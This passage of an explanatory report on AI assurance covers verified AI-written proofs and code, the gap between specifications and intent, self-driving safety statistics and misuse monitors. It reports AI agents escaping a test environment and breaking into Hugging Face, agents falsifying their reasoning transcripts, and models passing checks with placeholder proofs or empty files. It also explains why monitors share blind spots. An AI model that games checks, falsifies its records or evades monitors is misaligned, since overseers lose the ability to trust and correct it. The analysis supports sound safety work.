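Another benchmark, DafnyBench, tests whether a model can restore the hints that a verifier needs after they have been removed from a program. It contains over 750 programs, which average about 70 lines. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% with newer models, and that at least one of those models solved about 96% of the problems.

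In these tests people had already written both the program and the specification. The lean-zip project was more ambitious. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI translated the C compression library zlib into Lean, and that it proved the code correct after the code passed the library's test suite. He adds that nobody expected this to be possible yet. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), the project took about two months and 660 sessions with Claude Code, directed by the Lean developer Kim Morrison. The main theorem is that compressing any data below a size limit and then decompressing it returns exactly the original.

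*Who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. An AI agent ran lean-zip 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the software underlying every Lean program, and it found a way to make lean-zip hang or crash through an unverified part. Regehr's tests of CompCert had also found bugs only outside the proved code.

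AI agents are attempting larger systems too. In *GenDB-V* (2026), agents write database engines along with proofs that link how an engine reads its storage to what a query means. In *OSFoundry* (2026), agents wrote a complete operating system that starts up and passes its functional tests but has no machine-checked proofs. AI makes both proofs and unverified code easier to produce, so the verified share of the world's software may not rise.

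### An untrusted prover and a trusted kernel

The largest test of untrusted provers so far came from mathematics. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, and published the result on 20 November 2026. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take more than five years without a break. (The result also means that the scores in the Alignment Research Center's example about prime factors do cancel about as well as coin tosses.)

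Nobody had to read the proof to check that it was correct. Lean has a trusted kernel, a small program that checks every step against fixed rules and rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, whether the error is accidental or deliberate. This is why *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) can recommend using a language model as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates".

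Lean's community certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for the community's confidence: experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the files, two separate tools confirmed that the files proved that exact statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. One of those checkers took 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

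On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted the shorter version.

Kernels can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, with help from AI, published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. The disproof was false, but Lean's kernel accepted it. The developers fixed the bug an hour after someone reported it, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

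Nanoda, an independently written checker, would have caught this particular trick because it did not have the same bug (Lean, 2026). But it had a different bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Butler and Finelli's warning about redundant software therefore applies here too, especially since someone hunting for bugs can look for one in each checker.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a better remedy, a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. People still have to trust whatever checked con-leche and the set theory its proof relies on, but they no longer have to hope that its code is free of bugs. Breitner adds that AI models have become very good at finding bugs in kernels. However, Breitner had not seen one exploit such a bug without being asked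 to try.

Models more often take simpler shortcuts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit of 44 proofs from one model. All 44 compiled, but the auditors rejected 19 for relying on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that a system for translating theorems into Lean produced five files on its first run, which all compiled because they were empty. Listing the assumptions behind each proof exposes any use of "sorry", and comparing the theorem with an agreed statement exposes an empty file.

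### The statement of the theorem

That comparison works only if people have already agreed on a statement. They had agreed on one for the Riemann hypothesis, because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The release also contained a more general version, whose statement was new. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty or so lines that state the theorems and shows that changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in certain places would make some of the theorems false.

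Even experts get such details wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret these proofs, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier.

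In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), specialists translated 50 published theorems into Lean and reviewed one another's work. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations, and missing assumptions in seven of the original papers. A public collection of 3,604 statements had needed 511 corrections by October 2026.

Some statements are also very long. The AI company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that its author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and describes the existence of the proof as the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

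A valid proof may also establish less than the claim it accompanies. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of 290 results with code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with a Lean proof could easily assume that the main theorem had been verified.

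Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, studied a subtler mismatch. They gave ChatGPT a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a valid proof. The Lean proof established the theorem, but the written argument was still wrong.

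Bastounis and his co-authors also compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with the Lean proof that accompanies it. The paper shows that solutions can become infinite in a finite time. One of its lemmas limits the size of a function using four extra derivatives of the input, whereas the closest result in the Lean code needs five and has a different proof. The researchers accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they object to treating the code as a check on every step of the paper.

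They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a method that always works, but people can still check a particular text. If an AI proves one property of a program and overstates it in the documentation, the proof supports only the formal statement, so somebody has to read that statement.

### A sorting routine that returns nothing

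Mathematicians have had more than 160 years to agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, but somebody usually writes a program's specification just for that job, so it has no such history.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a verified sorting routine and specifies only that the output must be in order. For any two positions i and j in the output,

if i < j, then output[i] ≤ output[j]

The AI supplies this routine:

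```
def sort(items):
    return []
```

The output is always empty, so no elements can be out of order, and the routine meets its specification for every input. The proof takes a line or two, and any sound kernel will accept it.

The programmer could add that every item in the output must come from the input, but the empty list also satisfies that. Requiring every input item to appear in the output rules out the empty list but still allows the routine to turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. Requiring each value to appear exactly as many times in the output as in the input solves both problems. For a list of numbers, only one output then meets the specification.

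Even this specification leaves a lot undecided. A routine that tried every possible order until it found the right one would satisfy it, but 20 items have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and trying a billion a second could take 77 years. If the items are names, someone also has to decide what "in order" means. Sorting by the numbers that computers use for characters puts Émile after Zoe.

A human programmer asked to sort a list would be unlikely to return an empty one, because people know what sorting is for. An AI trained to get proofs accepted might do it, since that is the easiest way to pass the check. Better proof-finding doesn't help, because a perfect prover would immediately prove that a routine returning an empty list meets its specification.

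The main theorem about lean-zip has a similar gap. It would still hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged, so that nothing got smaller. Lean-zip does compress data, but the evidence for that comes from elsewhere, including its tests. The theorem also doesn't limit what the decompressor does with a file that this compressor did not produce, which is the kind of file an attacker would send.

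### Writing down what people want

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". Suppose someone asks for a program to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. They might want to keep one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or to drop every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A language model will probably write the first program without asking.

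Lahiri wants AI to translate such requests into specifications that a machine can check, ranging from a few tests to a full mathematical description. The main obstacle is finding out whether a specification is right, since only the user can say whether it matches what they meant.

Expert review is not a reliable substitute. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it, just as it did the sorting specification. The fix was to also require every shared element to appear in the result.

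An automatic check exposed the mistake. It starts from an example with a known answer, deliberately spoils the answer, and sees whether the specification notices. For the sorting routine, the example might be that [3, 1, 2] should become [1, 2, 3]. Here is how two of the specifications respond to three spoiled answers:

| Spoiled answer | "In order" | "In order, with the same number of each value" |
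|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | Rejected | Rejected |
| [1, 2] | Accepted | Rejected |
| [] | Accepted | Rejected |

The first specification catches one error in three, and the second catches them all. This check can be done before anyone writes the program. But like any test, it is only as good as its examples and spoiled answers, and it would not reveal that the routine might take 77 years to run.

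TiCoder, another system Lahiri describes, has a language model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user to approve or reject a possible result. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems. If all the candidate programs share the same misunderstanding, they won't disagree about it, so TiCoder won't ask the user about it.

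Full specifications are easiest to produce where people have already written the requirements down carefully. In a system called 3DGen, AI agents turn the official documents that define internet formats into formal descriptions, and a verified tool turns those into code that reads the data safely. It has produced code for 20 formats. Most business software has no such document, and Lahiri acknowledges that the research so far mainly concerns small, self-contained functions.

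### Verified code and broken mathematics

An exact specification can still leave out what users care about most. The verified SHA-256 code in the earlier table computes a short fingerprint of any file, and its 14,400 lines of proof show that it does so correctly. Users also rely on nobody being able to find two files with the same fingerprint, which the proof does not cover. An attacker who found such a pair might swap one file for the other unnoticed.

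That second belief is a *hardness assumption*, a claim that no one can solve a certain mathematical problem in a practical amount of time. Cryptographers can often prove that breaking a scheme would require solving such a problem, but they have to assume that the problem is hard. If someone found a quick solution, every proof about the code would still be valid, but the code would no longer protect anyone.

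AI has cast doubt on some of these assumptions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It also reported a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on findings that came closer to everyday use. Both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They describe no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the American government's new standards for resisting quantum computers. But both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

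The evidence for a hardness assumption is a long record of failed attacks, which is a form of testing. Like any test record, it applies only to the conditions under which it was collected. Decades of failed attempts by human mathematicians are evidence that a problem is hard for humans, but AI systems are a different kind of attacker. A mathematical discovery can therefore leave verified software unprotected even if its code and proof contain no errors.

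### Trusting the program and trusting its author

A verified program can be trustworthy for a stated task even if its author is not, so it is poor evidence of the author's trustworthiness. An honest AI and a dishonest one could both build up a long record of accepted proofs, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof.

A dishonest AI could still write harmful software that meets its specification. Suppose it writes a password checker and proves that the checker accepts the right password and rejects all others. The checker could take slightly longer to reject a guess when more of its first letters are correct. An attacker who timed the responses could then work out the password one letter at a time. The proof would still be valid because the specification did not mention time. A better specification would rule out this attack, but only if its writer had thought of it.

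An agent can also do harm while writing the program, because it needs access to a computer and Lean files can run commands as they compile. Proofs about the finished code do not replace precautions against this. Xena describes compiling a large AI-written proof in an isolated environment, in case it tried to delete files. The independent checks of the Riemann proof used an exported copy that could not run anything.

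Within these limits, AI-written software is the strongest case for premise 3, that formal proof can give assurance about untested situations. It also weakens premise 5, because verifying the code requires no theory of how the network that wrote it works. But the assurance applies to each program separately, and only to what its specification covers. It doesn't extend to the model's other outputs, such as medical advice, which a proof kernel cannot check.

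People also don't know how to specify a program for many uses of AI. A verified program can stop a car from exceeding a speed limit, but engineers still need a trained network to find a pedestrian in a camera image.

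## What has self-driving shown about the rival approaches?

Driving is the one task on which engineers have tried end-to-end training, formal rules and large-scale measurement. End-to-end training came first. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, put a camera and a small neural network in a Humvee. He would drive for a few minutes while the network learned to copy his steering, then let it steer. This worked until the Humvee swerved at a bridge and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel.

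Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* describes how Dean Pomerleau found out why his network failed at a bridge. He couldn't read the cause from the weights, so he tested the network's responses to many different images. It had been using roadside grass to find the direction of the road, and the bridge looked different. The network steered well on roads with grassy edges, so no number of tests on those roads would have exposed the flaw.

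### A formula for keeping a safe distance

One response is to put formal limits on what the car may do, however it makes its decisions. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes such limits in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The model came from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" concedes that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident. A car surrounded by others on a busy highway cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. The paper's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore requires only that the car never cause an accident. It turns the legal duty of care into rules about positions, speeds and accelerations, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. Engineers can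 check these rules without a general definition of harm.

The simplest rule sets the minimum gap between two cars in the same lane:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond. The rear car may accelerate by at most a during that time, and afterwards brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. (If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.)

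Suppose both cars are doing 30 metres per second, about 67 miles an hour. The response time is 1 second, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 and B is 8. Then

d = 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 ≈ 103 metres

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one resembles the heated-tank proof. Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must brake as the formula assumes until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The gap was safe just before the braking began, so the rear car has room to stop even if the front car brakes as hard as B allows. If the rear car stops, it cannot start again until the gap is safe. Each dangerous period therefore ends without a collision, and the next one begins from a safe gap.

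If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe gap is 114 metres. A rear car that kept a 103-metre gap could then hit the stationary front car at about 9.5 metres per second (21 miles an hour), even though it followed the rule exactly. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors acknowledge that the proof fails in this case. The rear car can't determine how hard the front car can brake, so they want regulators to set the figure that the rule assumes.

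If the rule allowed for unlimited braking by the front car, it would treat every car ahead as already stationary and require a gap of 159 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic. Better brakes on the rear car help more. Raising its guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² cuts the original 103-metre gap to 60 metres, or two seconds.

Other researchers have since checked part of RSS by machine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars in a model of RSS do not collide along the direction of travel, then translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. Running that code in a simulator shows where the simulated cars depart from the model. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to help human drivers brake in time, with guarantees that hold when everyone on the road follows the rules.

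RSS is an independent checker of the kind the guaranteed-safe framework calls for, and it has the same weakness. It needs the distance and speed of the car in front, which usually come from trained networks. If those networks miss the car, RSS can't calculate a safe following distance.

### Does end-to-end training need too much data?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua had already argued in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) that engineers should train perception in stages. They consider a system that fails only if several components fail together. For example, a car might miss an obstacle only if its camera system and its radar system both miss it.

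Suppose there are three such components, each of which fails once in a million cases. If the failures are nearly independent, so that earlier failures raise the chance of the next by at most 10%, all three fail together with a probability of at most

1.1³ × (10⁻⁶)³ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸

A few million examples are enough to check each component's own rate, but testing only the complete system would take around 10¹⁸ examples to establish the same figure. The claim that end-to-end training can need exponentially more data refers to this difference, so it is as much about checking the system as about training it.

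Nearly all of the saving comes from assuming that the components fail independently, an assumption that did not hold when Knight and Leveson tested redundant programs. Suppose the second component misses one in ten of the obstacles that the first one misses, and the third misses one in ten of those that remain. The joint failure rate is then 10⁻⁸, more than seven billion times the earlier figure. Heavy spray could plausibly cause several sensors to miss the same obstacle. To measure how strongly the failures are linked, engineers would have to observe components failing together, but such failures are rare, and engineers had hoped to avoid waiting for them.

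Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that the car almost never fails while all its components work, and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of a rare exception. But the modules cover only what their designers thought of. A car could detect every vehicle and lane correctly and still misread a police officer's hand signals if nobody had built a module for those signals.

Recent theory supports a milder version of the claim for models that reach an answer through a chain of steps, as language models do when they reason in writing. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) cites a proof that when a learner sees only questions and final answers, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to the number of steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that if the examples include the intermediate steps, the number needed does not depend on the length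 of the chain. For a hundred-step task, leaving out the intermediate steps could thus multiply the number of examples needed by about a hundred, which is a serious increase but not an exponential one.

End-to-end training also needs less data for some tasks. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a two-step task in which the final answer is always the same, whatever rule governs the first step. Learning the final answer therefore takes no examples, even though learning the rule can take arbitrarily many. The example is artificial, but real tasks can also have intermediate details that don't affect the outcome, such as the make of the car ahead when driving.

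Engineers disagree about which way the industry is moving. Ghalan and colleagues describe end-to-end networks as the latest stage in a long move away from hand-written rules. Supporters argue that errors build up when separately trained modules feed one another, and that a single network is easier to scale. Sifakis sees growing interest in the opposite move, from single networks to designs with distinct parts for perception, reasoning and memory.

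The choice between end-to-end and modular design has become a matter of degree, because many designs now combine the two. Developers train all the parts together but keep intermediate outputs that engineers can inspect and use in a separate rule. Such a car could be trained end-to-end and still obey a formula for safe distance. No public crash record compares end-to-end fleets with modular ones.

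### A proof about steering in fog

The steering network from the start of the report is the smallest of four that Ghalan and colleagues trained and verified in a simulator. Two steer on a highway and two on an arterial road, a main city street with tighter corners. For each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun. The arterial networks are the largest, with up to 101,888 neurons, because smaller ones failed their driving tests.

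For each condition, the researchers drove three laps and then used bound propagation to limit how far the condition could shift the steering. As in the fog example, the proof covers every strength of the condition, and the strength may change from one camera position to the next. These are the results:

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane, proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
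| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved | Stayed in lane, proved |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Arterial, all conditions | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, not proved | Stayed in lane, proved |

The proofs and the drives gave the same result in ten of the twelve cases. In the other two, the verifier correctly produced no proof, since the researchers found patterns of fog and darkness that pushed the steering past its limit. The drives could not have included these patterns, because their strength changes from one position to the next in a way the simulator's weather never does. Each proof took a few minutes on one GPU, about as long as driving one case.

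The proof's weakness is that it shows only that the average shift in steering over a whole lap stays within the 0.84-degree limit, not that the car stays in its lane. An average can hide a short, dangerous error. On the arterial road, the verifier checked 133 positions about 1.6 seconds apart, so an error of ten times the limit that lasted ten seconds would use up less than half of the permitted average. The researchers first tried limiting the shift on the worst single image, but this rejected networks that drove well.

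Their own results suggest that the average shift is an incomplete measure. In low sun at full strength, the arterial network trained only in clear conditions had an average shift of 37% of the limit, yet it left its lane on every lap. Ghalan and her co-authors attribute the failure to the shift at 60% strength, which reaches 187% of the limit. But they drove the laps at full strength, so the shift at 60% can't explain why the car left its lane. They have not yet driven at the intermediate strengths where they predict failures.

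The proofs also do not cover views from outside the recorded positions, such as those from a car that has begun to drift, and a blend of a day image and a night image is not the same as a picture of dusk. Still, Pomerleau had to guess which images to show his network, whereas this method covers a whole range of images at once. It is a useful addition to road tests for small networks, but it is far from a proof that a car can drive safely through a city, where it would also have to control its speed and avoid other road users.

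### Counting miles

A self-driving car's safety can be measured without a theory of how its network works, but this takes a lot of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. To have a good chance of showing that a car was 20% safer than human drivers, they would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

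Injuries are much more common, so a similar demonstration for them takes only 3.9 million failure-free miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before releasing their cars, and suggested pilot schemes as an intermediate step.

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors were more pessimistic because they set a stricter target. They thought society would want machines to cause a thousand times fewer deaths than human drivers, which would take about 30 billion miles to demonstrate, and the count would restart whenever someone changed the planning software. They did not think simulated miles could replace real ones. A simulator that accurately predicts accidents for one version of the software may be wrong about the next if the new version confuses human drivers by behaving oddly.

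Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, began offering driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It then expanded to other cities and kept logging miles while carrying passengers. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. But that calculation assumed no deaths and a single, unchanging system, whereas Waymo's total combines many software releases. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

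The record is informative for less rare outcomes. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, excluding freeways, and adjusts for how much its cars drive in each part of a city. The counts below follow from its published percentages and differences. The last column is an approximate 95% interval that allows for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but treats the human rate as exact.

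| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The human rate is less certain than these intervals imply. Waymo raised the human figure for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

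Independent researchers find a smaller but still large effect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Because Waymo had only 64 such crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%, allowing for chance alone. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

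Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because many of the cars are empty, whereas a human-driven car always has a driver who could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crash reports from every American operator and found that 52% of the cars in driverless crashes had nobody inside. In the more severe crashes, empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in how often somebody was hurt. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is aboard, have fallen by a similar amount.

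The comparison group matters too, because it includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated in the same way. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims that used a harder comparison. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in recent cars with modern safety features.

Rear-end crashes make up 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Jang found the same imbalance across all operators. Under RSS the car behind is normally responsible, so most of these crashes would probably have happened even if Waymo's cars had provably followed every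 rule.

Waymo's record falls well short of Sifakis's standard for critical systems, which is no more than one failure in 100 million hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Waymo's cars had one serious crash in about 3 million hours, regardless of fault. Human drivers on the same streets would have had one in about 160,000 hours. Road safety has never met aviation standards, and a car can be much safer than human drivers without meeting them.

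### What regulators ask for

American regulators rely heavily on evidence gathered after cars are on the road. California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report their crashes since 2014, and the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, has done so nationally since 2021. Neither requirement makes it easy to compare these cars with human drivers. NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for the other operators. IIHS concludes that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

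Changes to reporting rules can also distort trends. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates total mileage from Waymo's figures and its share of the market. By this estimate, incidents involving injury or damage fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. But NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in 2025, which may explain some of the fall.

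Before releasing a self-driving system, developers usually make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo has one for its driverless service and later checks it against the crash record. Several industry standards guide these arguments: ISO 26262 covers faults in components, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, and UL 4600 covers autonomous products as a whole. Ghalan and colleagues point out that end-to-end networks fit such standards badly because the standards call for engineers to list the ways a component can fail. They offer their proofs as one part of a safety case and say that a certificate does not mean a car is approved for road use.

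A safety case also helps answer the objection that every software change resets the mileage count. Waymo's newest release has driven only some of the company's 271 million miles, so the total can't show that this release is safe. It does show that Waymo's process for approving releases has worked well so far, which is a reason to expect the next release to be safe. The argument would be much weaker for a release that replaced most of the system.

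### From robotaxis to general-purpose AI

Measurement worked for self-driving because people can count miles and crashes, and can compare the results with human drivers on the same streets. A general-purpose language model has no good equivalent for any of these. Conversations are a poor substitute for miles because one about drug doses is much more likely to hurt someone than one about soup. Harm is also harder to count, since someone who follows bad medical advice may never trace the illness back to it, whereas a crash usually leaves damage and often a police report. And nobody knows how often human advisers cause harm per question across everything people ask a chatbot.

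A failure by an AI model could also do more harm than a car crash. A crash injures a few people, so a company can expand city by city and stop if the early results are bad. If a model helped someone carry out a major cyberattack, that one failure could do more harm than all its earlier successes did good. Failures can spread faster too, since one published prompt may defeat the safeguards on every copy of a model the same day. Waymo's years of data on separate crashes give little information about the likelihood of a failure that affects the whole fleet at once, such as a bad software update.

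Driverless cars also have the advantage of doing one job in places their operators choose. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. They can also request human help in confusing situations. By contrast, the users of a general-purpose model decide what to do with it, and the developer may learn of a new use only after it has become common.

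A developer can recover some of these conditions by using a general model for a narrow job. A hospital might use one to sort appointment requests by urgency while nurses sort a random sample of the same requests. The hospital would then know how many requests the model handled, how many it got wrong, and how often nurses made the same mistakes. It could start with one clinic and add others as the number of handled requests grew, as Waymo did with cities. The results would not show how reliable the same model's legal advice is.

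Formal rules carry over from driving to other uses of AI where an action has measurable limits. A spending cap on an agent, like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), restricts the action without explaining the network. But RSS covers driving, a well-understood activity with centuries of law about who is at fault, and it still had to leave the braking figure to regulators. For most of what general-purpose AI does, nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent of a safe distance between cars.

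## What can monitoring and interpretability add without proof?

A spending cap or a safe following distance works because somebody can write it as a formula. There is no such formula for a harmful conversation, but people can label thousands of conversations as harmful or harmless and train a network to predict the labels. This learned monitor scores each conversation and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms, so a catch rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

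*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Anthropic uses, in which the model judges its own conversations. After each of Claude's answers, the software adds a short instruction asking about the safety of the conversation. Claude replies with the kind of harm, if any, a priority for human review and a one-sentence reason. This adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

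If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, then out of a million the monitor would flag 78 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real. Reviewers can't read every flagged conversation with equal care, which is why the priority score matters. The 78% also measures agreement with another classifier, so a harm that neither detects isn't counted as a miss. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

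Other monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitor, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

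Such a monitor is only as reliable as the text it reads. Investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. According to Henry, METR found that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. Determined users and capable models may find ways around any learned monitor, so developers usually run several.

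### Two checks that each miss 1%

The chance that two checks both miss a failure is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose each of two checks misses 1% of failures. If their errors are independent, the second check also misses 1% of the failures that the first one misses, so together they miss 0.01%, or one failure in 10,000. If the second check misses every failure that the first one misses, it adds nothing, and together they still miss 1%.

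Most pairs probably fall somewhere between. Suppose 2% of failures are hard to spot, and every check misses 40% of those and about 0.2% of the rest. Each check still misses 1% overall, because 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.002 is about 0.01. Here is the share of failures that would get past one, two and three such checks:

| Number of checks | Independent errors | Some failures hard for every check | Identical errors |
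|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.32% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.13% | 1% |

In the third column, the only thing the checks have in common is that the same cases are hard for all of them. That alone makes two checks miss 32 times as many failures as they would if they were independent, and a third check helps much less than the first two did.

Two learned monitors are likely to share a blind spot for kinds of harm that nobody has labelled, because developers train them on harm already recognised. They may also start from the same language model, and one may be trained on the other's verdicts. When a model assesses itself, a cover story that got the model to answer a request may also lead it to classify the request as harmless.

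Testers can measure how often two checks miss the same failure, but only if they have enough known failures to test them on. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that two checks together miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 failures takes 30,000 known failures, none of which both checks miss. Serious real failures are much scarcer than that, so testers write artificial ones, which tend to resemble one another and the training examples.

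Checks that work in different ways are more likely to be independent. A story that misleads two language models has no effect on a payment limit, because the limit doesn't depend on the conversation.

### Reading a network's internal activity

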